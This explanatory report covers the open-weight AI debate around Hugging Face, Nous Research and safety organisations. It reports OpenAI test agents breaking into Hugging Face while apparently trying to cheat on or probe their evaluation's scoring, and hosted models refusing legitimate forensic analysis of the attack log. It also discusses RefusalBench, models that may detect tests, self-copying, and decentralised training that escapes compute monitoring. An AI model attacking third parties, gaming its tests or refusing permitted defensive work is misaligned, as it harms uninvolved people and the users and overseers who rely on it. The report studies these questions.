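Mitchell and her colleagues ranked AI agents by how much the model's output determines what the program does next. At the lowest level, the model only processes text and has no effect on the program's course. At successive levels above that, it chooses between paths a programmer has written, picks tools and the instructions for them, and decides whether to take another step. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code and isn't confined to what people planned for it.

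They argued that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, because the user gives up more control. A person can ignore a chatbot's false answer, but an agent may act on the same mistake before anyone notices. An agent that manages someone's affairs also needs access to their messages and accounts, so a fault or a break-in can expose more. As a warning, the researchers cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Crews prepared for war until people checked the report against other warning systems and found the error. The researchers recommended clear levels of autonomy, reliable ways for people to stay in control, and methods for checking that an agent keeps within its limits. They accepted that less autonomous agents could be useful.

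This argument requires only that an AI make ordinary mistakes and have enough access. The AI need not want power or be more intelligent than people. Someone could therefore accept the argument whether they think AI takeover is a fantasy or fear it above everything else. The argument would also apply to both closed and open systems.

The line is hard to draw in practice. Programming agents routinely write and run new code, often on an isolated computer that limits the damage they can do. Hugging Face distributes smolagents, a library for building agents that act by writing code. The library's developers could say that isolation keeps such agents below full autonomy, but then whether the ban covers an agent depends on how well its isolation works.

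Mitchell also objects to the way many safety organisations rank the dangers of AI. In March 2023 she and her co-authors on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Connor Leahy had signed. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already happening: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, floods of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

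For Clément Delangue, the chief executive, that last concern is the main one, and his remedy is to spread the technology as widely as possible. The policy staff agree with him about openness but spend more effort on the conditions of access. Mitchell and her co-authors call for a ban on one kind of system, whoever holds it, though Delangue's speeches give no hint that anyone at the company wants one. The positions are compatible, and Ghosh put his name to two of the documents within two months.

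### The attack of July 2026

Seventeen months after that paper, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous system of agents carried out from start to finish over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications.

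Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had helped detect the intrusion. The staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They gave the job to closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

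The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished in hours work that they said would normally take days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it. It supposed that the agents used either a closed model that someone had tricked into cooperating or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

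*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a longer account that Hugging Face published later. Hugging Face believed the agent was trying to cheat on its test and had worked out that the company might host the solutions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and gave a slightly different account in August. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

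The company advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before they need it. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it reported the problem to the providers.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead when time is short. The data would have been a reason to prefer a local model even if the closed models had not refused. Hugging Face has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on open models, but its claim that Anthropic's models refused is specific and concerns a named company's products.

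One incident cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. GLM 5.2 was useful because it would analyse attack material no matter who sent it, and an attacker could benefit from that too. The incident also does not show that defenders need open weights, since closed providers could verify security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. Hugging Face also had powerful computers and specialists. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small organisation could do the same, and another replied that a few compact machines would be enough, but neither had tested this in an attack.

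The attack provides little evidence about the misuse of open or closed models. The agents belonged to a developer that was testing them, so the attack didn't involve a customer getting past a closed service's filters or a criminal downloading weights. It fits the ethics researchers' warning better, because agents with a narrow task and too few limits harmed people who weren't involved.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that an American model had attacked an American company, Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to defend itself. Hugging Face chose this open model although it had told the White House in 2025 that the United States must lead in open-source AI.

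### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, put the investors' share at about $11.9 billion. Up to $1 billion more would go to employees who join Nvidia, as equity meant to encourage them to stay.

Less than a year before, in late 2025, Hugging Face had turned down a much smaller deal, Nvidia's offer to invest $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion. The company said it did not want a single dominant investor who could sway its decisions, according to OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal*. Its backers at the time included Nvidia's rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, so no chipmaker controlled it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Delangue approached him about the later sale.

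Huang, who had co-written the July letter for open weights, promised that the platform would remain open to models from every developer and that users could choose their chips and cloud providers without needing Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that developers stay on the platform because it is neutral about hardware (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). Nvidia could also benefit while keeping the promise. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were gaining popularity weeks before the technology press did.

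Huang's promises cover chips, cloud services and whose models the site will carry. Hugging Face's approach to risk also relies on its own judgement, because its staff decide which models break the rules and advise governments on what the rules should be. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models, so after the sale the moderators may have to judge their own employer's models. Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that independent evaluators matter because a developer's interests can bias its findings, and the same reasoning now applies to Hugging Face's own staff. When he announced the deal, Huang said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he did not say how moderation or policy work would stay independent.

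Nvidia still needs regulators to clear the deal. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Justice Department was asking in October whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. The department was already investigating Nvidia's wider conduct. Such questions do not always lead to a lawsuit.

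The promises also looked less secure for a time in November, when Huang resigned for reasons unrelated to the purchase. Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI "harder than ever", quoted in Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reported that the board reinstated him on 23 November. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that, as of 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

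## Nous Research's case for models controlled by their users

Nous Research, in which Nvidia has also invested, thinks that the person using a model should decide how it behaves, and that neither its developer nor a government should overrule them.

### The argument against closed development

In *Open Source AI Ethics*, an essay published during the 2024 US presidential campaign, Nous Research argued that every closed project eventually leaks, because employees change jobs, most people can be bribed, and an attacker needs only one mistake. It cited a break-in to OpenAI's internal messages, a data leak at Anthropic and the leak of Miqu, a Mistral model. It concluded that relying on total secrecy for safety is "security theatre", a measure that looks protective but does little.

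Of these examples, only Miqu involved a model's weights. The other two show that AI companies are vulnerable, but not that outsiders have obtained their strongest models. Imperfect secrecy can also be useful, since delaying a leak by a year gives others a year to prepare. Nous's argument works best against plans that depend on weights staying secret forever.

Nous also expected openness to make AI more secure. It cited figures showing that the community behind Linux, an open-source operating system, finds and fixes flaws more than 50% faster than closed competitors. But anyone who prefers the old version of an open model can keep using it without the correction.

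The essay is as much about politics as about security. Nous asked left-leaning readers to imagine Donald Trump controlling licences for AI, and right-leaning readers to imagine Kamala Harris deciding what counts as misinformation. It accepted that closed companies have a right to exist and thanked them for advancing the field. But it suspected that some of the industry's talk of safety served to keep competitors out and was a deliberate attempt to confuse hypothetical catastrophes with the question of whether a chatbot may say something controversial.

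Jeffrey Quesnelle, the chief executive, ranks the dangers in the same way. According to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, a summary of a podcast interview with him, he thinks a tiny elite controlling what billions of people see and hear is a bigger threat than a rogue superintelligence. He also admitted that ethical arguments alone will not win many users, so open models have to perform as well as closed ones. TWiT labels the summary as AI-generated and human-reviewed.

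### Steering a model through its system prompt

Quesnelle thinks a model should be aligned with its user, who should decide its values and personality. Nous calls a model that leaves these choices to the user "neutrally aligned".

Users make the choice mainly through the system prompt, a text given to the model before the conversation with instructions for how to treat everything that follows, such as to answer only in pirate speech. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) described training a model to follow such instructions "exactly". They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens, mostly example conversations, and removed the examples in which a model refused a request. Models learn to refuse largely by imitating such examples. Hermes 3 became so sensitive to the system prompt that its largest version did not always act like a helpful assistant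 when the prompt was empty.

Teknium and colleagues reasoned that a language model can do very little until people give it the power to act by building applications around it, so they wanted guardrails in the application. They thought refusals trained into the model closed off whole lines of thought in advance, and wrote that "for Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". Putting guardrails in the application makes sense for a business that offers a model to its own customers. A crime writer's assistant and a children's tutor need different limits, and the people who build them know more about their users than the model's developer does.

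Hermes 4 followed in August 2025. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared its behaviour with that of other models in role-play, political analysis and similar tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often broke off to remind the user that they were AIs, while Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. When the system prompt told the models not to flatter the user, most only became less polite, but Hermes 4 also changed how it reasoned about the conversation. Renaming its role from "assistant" to "me" in the chat format made it write more like an equal. These findings are the developers' impressions of selected answers, and the report gives no counts.

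### RefusalBench

Nous Research wrote a test called RefusalBench to measure how often models refuse requests. Nous's *Hermes 4 14B* describes it as a test of a model's willingness to help in situations that other models commonly disallow. Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, then judged whether each answer was a refusal.

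A model scores by answering in 29 of the categories. Nous reversed the scoring in the other three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm), so a model scores there by refusing. The results below are averages of five runs.

| Model | RefusalBench score, August 2025 | Weights public at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning before it answers | 57.1 | Yes |
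| Grok 4 | 51.3 | No |
| Hermes 4 405B, answering directly | 43.2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 | No |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 | Yes |

Publishing a model's weights and training it to refuse less are separate decisions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused more than any closed model in the table, and the closed Grok 4 scored close to Hermes. Size did not explain the scores either, since the smallest Hermes 4, with 14 billion weights, reached 74.3 when it reasoned before answering.

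The test counts refusals but doesn't measure whether an answer was correct, useful or dangerous. It also combines all the categories into one number, so a model could score well by answering harmless questions that others refuse, or by helping with crimes. Nous published the models' answers, so anyone can check which kind of answer raised a model's score.

Nous reversed the scoring for three categories, conceding that a developer should sometimes decide what a model refuses. Its description of the test does not explain why it chose these three. They have little effect on the overall score. If each category has about the same number of prompts, a model that answered every request, including those about trafficking, would score about 91, well above Hermes.

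The scores are now out of date, since the other developers have replaced most of these models. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* announced a later model with 36 billion weights and claimed that it beat all popular models on RefusalBench. In October 2026, the releases listed on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page included no newer general-purpose Hermes model, only specialised models for mathematics and programming, and the agent itself.

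### Users who mean harm

The main objection to Nous's view is that a model that obeys its user will also obey a user planning a crime. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the application's guardrails. Nous's idea of alignment also concerns only the developer and the user, while the victim of a fraud or cyberattack is usually neither.

Nous Research replied that tools are neutral, and that people can use a hammer to build a house or to kill someone. It argued that criminals ignore rules by definition, so restrictions would mostly affect honest people, and that American restrictions would not apply to foreign developers. It added that search engines and books already contain dangerous information, and that language models will not turn people into bioterrorists, just as celebrity cookbooks have not turned people into Michelin-starred chefs.

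The cookbook comparison leaves out what makes a language model useful, which is that it can answer questions about a particular failure and suggest the next step. Nous itself expects a great deal from this kind of help, since it warned that regulation might prevent a cure for cancer. If AI can help a researcher that much, it could presumably help a malicious one too. Measuring the marginal risk of today's models takes experiments, and the essay offers none.

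Nous has a better defence, which is that it fine-tunes models other companies have already published. The main training of the largest Hermes 3 model took only 2,086 chip-hours, or about 16 hours on the 128 AI chips that Teknium and colleagues used. A capable attacker could do much the same with Llama, so most of the added danger comes from Meta's decision to publish it. But Nous still saves less capable attackers that work, and the defence would not cover a powerful model that Nous trained from scratch.

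### Training over the internet

Nous also wants people who do not own a large data centre to be able to train models. Developers normally train on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, and keep them close together because they exchange so much data. In the simplest arrangement, each step of training goes like this:

1. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and receives a different batch of text.
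2. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change to predict its own batch better. These proposed changes are called gradients.
3. The GPUs send one another their gradients and average them.
4. Every GPU makes the same average change to its copy, and the next step begins.

The obstacle to training over the internet is that GPUs must exchange gradients, which contain one number for every weight. Nous developed DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet) to reduce the amount of data exchanged. According to Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO*, which reproduces the project's own description, the idea came from another Nous method, DeMo. With DeMo, each GPU sends the larger changes first and accumulates the small ones until their total is significant.

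*A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) compares two training runs of a model with 1.2 billion weights on 32 GPUs, one normal and one using DisTrO. In the normal run, each GPU received 74.4 gigabytes at every step. With DisTrO, each received 86.8 megabytes (2.8 from each of the other 31 GPUs), which is 857 times less.

On a home connection that downloads 100 megabits a second, the download for each training step would take about seven seconds with DisTrO (86.8 megabytes) and about an hour and 40 minutes without it (74.4 gigabytes). Over the 25,000 steps of training, the downloads alone would take two days with DisTrO and nearly five years without it. Home connections are usually slower at uploading. At 10 megabits a second, a GPU would need more than a minute to send its 2.8 megabytes to each of the others separately. Peng and colleagues therefore suggested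 that each GPU send its contribution once, which takes about two seconds, to servers that pass it on.

The DisTrO model ended up slightly better at predicting text, although its training took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. Peng and colleagues did not yet fully understand why the method worked, or know whether the saving would hold for larger models. They claimed in their summary that DisTrO cuts communication by 10,000 to 100,000 times, far more than the 857 times they measured. Early tests had reached 10,000 times only for fine-tuning. In the project's description, the claimed reduction is 1,000 to 10,000 times.

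Nous trained a 15-billion-weight model with DisTrO in December 2024, then built Psyche, a network that lets owners of GPUs in different places join a training run. A program on Solana, a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain together), tracks the run, while the GPUs send their gradients directly to each other. Nous fine-tuned Hermes 4.3 twice, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche nodes, and reported that the Psyche version did better on its tests. The nodes were in data centres rather than people's homes. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B* lists the starting model as one from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so ByteDance had already done the expensive first stage of training.

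### Consequences for monitoring data centres

Some proposals for governing AI depend on large data centres being easy to find. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, so a government could identify their owners, require reports on large training runs and order dangerous ones to stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". In the most sceptical view it considers, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training.

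*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several of its sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and nobody is in charge. Either could help a developer evade a reporting limit by splitting a run among several cloud providers, much as money launderers split deposits. A government might also be unable to shut down a decentralised run, because no single owner would control it. No network was fully decentralised when the paper was written.

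Nous wants training to be hard for any one authority to control. It called distributed training a "prudent counterbalance" to the abuse of power, and The Block described Psyche as a network for training "censorship-resistant" models. Psyche would protect against a government that used its control over data centres to suppress political speech, but it would also make it harder for a government to stop a training run that was producing a dangerous model.

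Decentralised training runs are still far too small to compete with the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest, including Nous's Consilience 40B, had used about 1,000 times less computation than a leading model such as Grok 4. These runs took between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. Even the largest used less than 1/150 of the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations that triggered reporting under President Biden's 2023 order, so its organisers would not have had to report it even if they had trained the model in a single building.

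Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used for decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against five-fold for frontier models, and that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubted that they would, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips, and it thought decentralised runs were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could train a frontier model by the standards of late 2025.

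Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, also thought the fears exaggerated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they pointed out that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, even if those chips are spread across many buildings. A government could monitor those companies' purchases instead of looking for buildings. This would work for distributed training by large companies, but less well for a network of thousands of small owners. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, also needs less communication between chips and has become a larger part of training.

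Regulators therefore face a more immediate problem with models somewhat behind the frontier. A rule that relies on monitoring large data centres can cover only models that need one, and decentralised training lets people build larger models without one. Kryś and colleagues took no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad overall. They noted that it could spread power more widely and let people train models on private data without handing the data over. They also expected export controls on chips to remain useful, since training over the internet does not reduce the number of chips a model needs.

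### Investors and the agent business

Cryptocurrency investors paid for much of this work. The Block reported that Nous raised about $20 million in its early rounds from backers including the cryptocurrency investor Balaji Srinivasan and Raj Gokal, a co-founder of Solana. In April 2025 the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm led a $50 million round that valued Nous's planned digital token at $1 billion. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* gave $65 million for the 2025 funding, possibly by adding an earlier $15 million. Co-founder Karan Malhotra called the founders "crypto native" but said they had been wary of using a blockchain until DisTrO gave them a reason to.

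In October 2026 Nous announced a further $90 million in funding. Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, named Robot Ventures as the lead investor and listed Nvidia, Samsung and 1789 Capital among the others. Under30CEO's *Open Source AI Agent Maker Nous Research Targets Business Users* (2026) gave the same amount but did not list 1789 Capital. Both put the total raised to date at $158 million. Nous had warned in its essay that companies become more entwined with politicians as they grow. The president's son, Donald Trump Jr., is a partner at 1789 Capital, although neither report suggests that the firm influences Nous's decisions.

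Nous had annualised revenue of about $36 million in mid-September and hoped to pass $100 million before the end of 2026. It gives away Hermes Agent under a licence that allows almost any use, and plans to sell a business version. Subscribers can run the agent on more than 300 models, so many may be using other developers' models, with whatever refusals those developers trained into them.

Hermes Agent also weakens the argument Nous made for Hermes 3. In 2024 Teknium and colleagues could argue that a language model does little by itself, but Hermes Agent can browse the web, run programs and work unattended on a schedule. By their reasoning, the guardrails now belong in the agent, which Nous also makes. Nous lets users run the agent's commands in isolated environments, but this does not stop a user from giving it a harmful task.

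### Risks that Nous has not addressed

Nous has said little about the risk of people losing control of an advanced AI. In its 2024 essay, it mentions "unaligned AI" only to argue that such a system would ignore rules, and jokes that Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was closed-source. In the DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues considered privacy, energy use and sabotage of a training run, but not how anyone would stop a run that was going wrong.

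Unlike EleutherAI's 2021 post, Nous's essay does not name a model size that the company would withhold. The tests in the Hermes 4 report do not measure whether the model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Nous Research's index of its main web pages lists its development principles and research thesis but no safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities would lead it to withhold a model.

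## What safety organisations and effective altruists say about open weights

Safety organisations have proposed limits of a kind that Nous has not set for itself, but they disagree about what to limit. Some want governments to stop anyone from training the most powerful models, which would leave no weights to publish. Others would allow the publication of models below a certain level of danger, and some safety researchers think campaigning against open models at all would be a mistake. Effective altruists have no common policy either, and the EA funder Open Philanthropy has given money to EleutherAI.

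### The case for restricting release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the case in detail. Its lead author, Elizabeth Seger, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy. She and her co-authors agreed that open-source publication had so far brought large net benefits, for AI as well as for ordinary software. But they expected the balance to change for some future models, which might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

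They thought publishing such a model would be riskier than offering it through a hosted service. Users can disable the safeguards or fine-tune the model to give it dangerous new abilities, and the developer can't see them do it. The results of safety tests done before release may therefore not apply to the model people end up using. Nobody can undo the release. The developer can publish a corrected version, but someone who wants to exploit a fault has good reason not to install it.

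Software developers can't recall published code either, yet openness often makes software more secure. Seger and colleagues thought AI models would be different because their faults take a long time to study and often have no simple fix. A programmer can usually fix a mistake in a web browser by rewriting a few lines, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and researchers rarely know which ones to change.

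The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), answering the same NTIA request as Hugging Face, wrote that people keep finding ways to get more out of finished models through better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning. A model that seems harmless at release could become dangerous a year later, when its developer can no longer withdraw it. MIRI also worried about future models that could copy themselves to computers where nobody monitors them. A large company might learn to prevent this, but once the weights were public, every user, however careless, would have to prevent it too. MIRI concluded that no developer should be free to expose the public to extreme risks without the public's consent.

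MIRI accepted that restricting weights hinders outside researchers, who use them to study how models work and how to make them safer. It saw this as a good reason to make the models of 2024 more open. For stronger models, MIRI, like Seger and colleagues, proposed supervised access, in which approved researchers examine a model without taking away a copy. Biderman's complaint that companies suspend researchers' accounts shows why open-model developers distrust this idea. Under MIRI's version, the government would fund such access and give companies incentives to grant it.

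The argument for caution depends on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. It therefore applies best to the first model with a dangerous ability, and EleutherAI's 2021 reasoning would also have supported caution in that case.

### Limits on all powerful models

MIRI now wants governments to halt the development of the most capable models, whether open or closed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored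 facilities.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight models, took four to five times as much computation as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Even EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, from 2022, took about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a training run of that size would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

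Nous would face a further obstacle because the treaty lists decentralised training among the fields of research that governments should control or prohibit. The largest decentralised training runs so far would also need approval.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. If that continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train a dangerous model, and governments would have to monitor those too, which they consider morally undesirable. They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself. They also want to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control its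 use, which would mean finding every copy if its weights were public.

They admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. As a last resort, the treaty would permit military strikes on facilities building one. MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept all this soon and has suggested reaching it in stages, starting with sharing information.

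PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty too. PauseAI (2024) would let developers train models more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. An international agency would approve each deployment and any new training run above a certain model size. PauseAI suggested a threshold of one billion weights, which is below the 1.2 billion in the small model that Nous used to test DisTrO. PauseAI would consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods, including those for decentralised training, and compared enforcement to existing bans on illegal pornography. It would also make developers liable for crimes committed with their models, which would be hardest on those who publish weights, because they can't monitor their users.

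Open-weight models have since surpassed GPT-4, so PauseAI's limit would now stop their successors, but the public would still have access to GPT-4's abilities. ControlAI campaigns against building superintelligence, and a ban on that would also apply to both open and closed developers.

### Restrictions above a danger threshold

Seger and colleagues recommended that developers keep some highly capable models closed, "at least initially", rather than halt all open releases. Developers would reconsider as society became better protected and safeguards improved. Before deciding whether to release a model, they would assess what it could do, including after fine-tuning. Where the stakes were high enough, governments would enforce the decision through licences, fines or liability law. In 2023 the researchers thought existing models had arguably not reached the critical level of capability.

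The paper had more than 20 authors from many institutions, who stated that none of them necessarily agreed with all of it, so it was not a statement of GovAI's position. They thanked Biderman and Solaiman for comments, so people from EleutherAI and Hugging Face had at least seen the argument and responded to it before publication.

Later proposals define the danger differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), whose lead author Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted independent experts to test any model that might have this ability. They acknowledged that publishing weights can help safety research, but objected to treating publication as a principle to follow regardless of risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations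 (CFG), a European think tank, proposes a tiered approach to release. CFG argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

MIRI's answer to NTIA was stricter because it put the burden of proof on the developer. MIRI considered release appropriate only if "one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm". It said no existing test could rule out a dangerous ability, partly because a model might recognise the test and behave differently. Even a reliable test would not cover abilities that people added later by fine-tuning. MIRI accepted the models of 2024 because they were weak, but a developer with a much stronger model could not have met this standard.

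EleutherAI had a limit of one quadrillion parameters, so it agreed with Seger and colleagues that some models should stay closed. They disagreed about how high the limit should be and who should enforce it. EleutherAI set its own limit, far above the size of any model then in existence, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted governments to step in if developers didn't act voluntarily.

### Safety researchers who would not campaign for a ban

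Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research organisation Redwood Research thinks that some open releases would kill many people, but that safety advocates should not campaign against them. He explained this view in mid-2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its newest model would significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

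Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his count killed around 30 million people. He thought such models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.3 points, or a deadlier pandemic. He called the estimate very uncertain.

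He weighed these deaths against the risk of AI taking control from humans, which he put at roughly 30%. He expected open weights to reduce that risk a little by helping safety researchers outside the large companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Since a takeover could kill most or all people, he thought even a small reduction probably outweighed the deaths from bioterrorism. He would not campaign for such releases, because the deaths were likely and the benefit was uncertain. But he thought safety advocates would waste political support by fighting a popular cause that might help them.

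The benefit depends on outside researchers using the models. One reader objected that safety researchers had rarely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt agreed that further releases might make little difference.

He expected to change his mind about releases once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times faster, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Even then, he was unsure a campaign would be worthwhile, because he doubted large companies or governments would want to publish such models. In the meantime, he wanted safety advocates to hold companies to their own safety policies, and developers to remove virology from their training data. He guessed this might reduce the danger by a factor of two or three.

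Other safety researchers also worry more about closed developers. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes conversations with several who expected any loss of control to happen first inside a large company, where the most capable models are. They thought the world would then have time to prepare before open models caught up. The attack on Hugging Face fits this expectation, since the models that escaped were OpenAI's.

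In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* disputed the July letter's argument that open models help defenders. It gave the example of a deadly pathogen, where AI might speed up work on a vaccine but many people would die before it was ready. The issue did not ask for restrictions on open weights.

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have worked with EleutherAI to make open-weight models safer. This work is useful to anyone who expects developers to keep publishing weights, including people who disapprove.

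| Body | Document or project | Date | Demand or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, approve and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict some AI research |
| PauseAI | PauseAI's policy proposal | October 2024 | No training beyond GPT-4's level without a guarantee of safety; an agency to approve deployment |
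| MIRI | MIRI's answer to NTIA | March 2024 | Release weights only with confidence that this will not cause significant harm |
| GovAI and other institutions | Paper by Seger and colleagues | 2023 | Keep some highly capable models closed, at least initially; assess risks first |
| Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) and co-authors | *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | Do not release weights of models able to create weapons of mass destruction; test suspected ones |
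| CFG | *Beyond the Binary* | February 2026 | A tiered approach to release |
| Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety newsletter | August 2026 | No restriction requested; disputes that openness favours defenders |
| Greenblatt (Redwood Research) | Forum post by Greenblatt | Mid-2025 | Do not campaign against models that could help amateurs make bioweapons; filter training data |
| FAR.AI | Research programme with EleutherAI | 2026 | Builds safety into open-weight models from the first stage of training |
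| UK AI Security Institute | Deep Ignorance, with EleutherAI | 2025 | Keeps dangerous biology out of the training data |

### Scott Alexander's argument for waiting

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers among rationalists and effective altruists. He published *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026, when some supporters of the July letter suspected his community of leading the opposition. He replied that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral", and that he knew of none that made open weights central to its campaigning. A few, he wrote, had proposed policies that would end open weights, but regarded this as collateral damage. He said he might have missed some.

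Alexander himself is neutral on open-weight AI, although he doubts that it can last. He thinks nobody can keep an open model permanently safe, since anyone can retrain it. But he sees little reason to single out open models as a takeover risk while the large companies don't know how to align theirs either. If they learn how, he expects their models to be about six months ahead of the open ones, which would leave time to warn people and prepare a defence.

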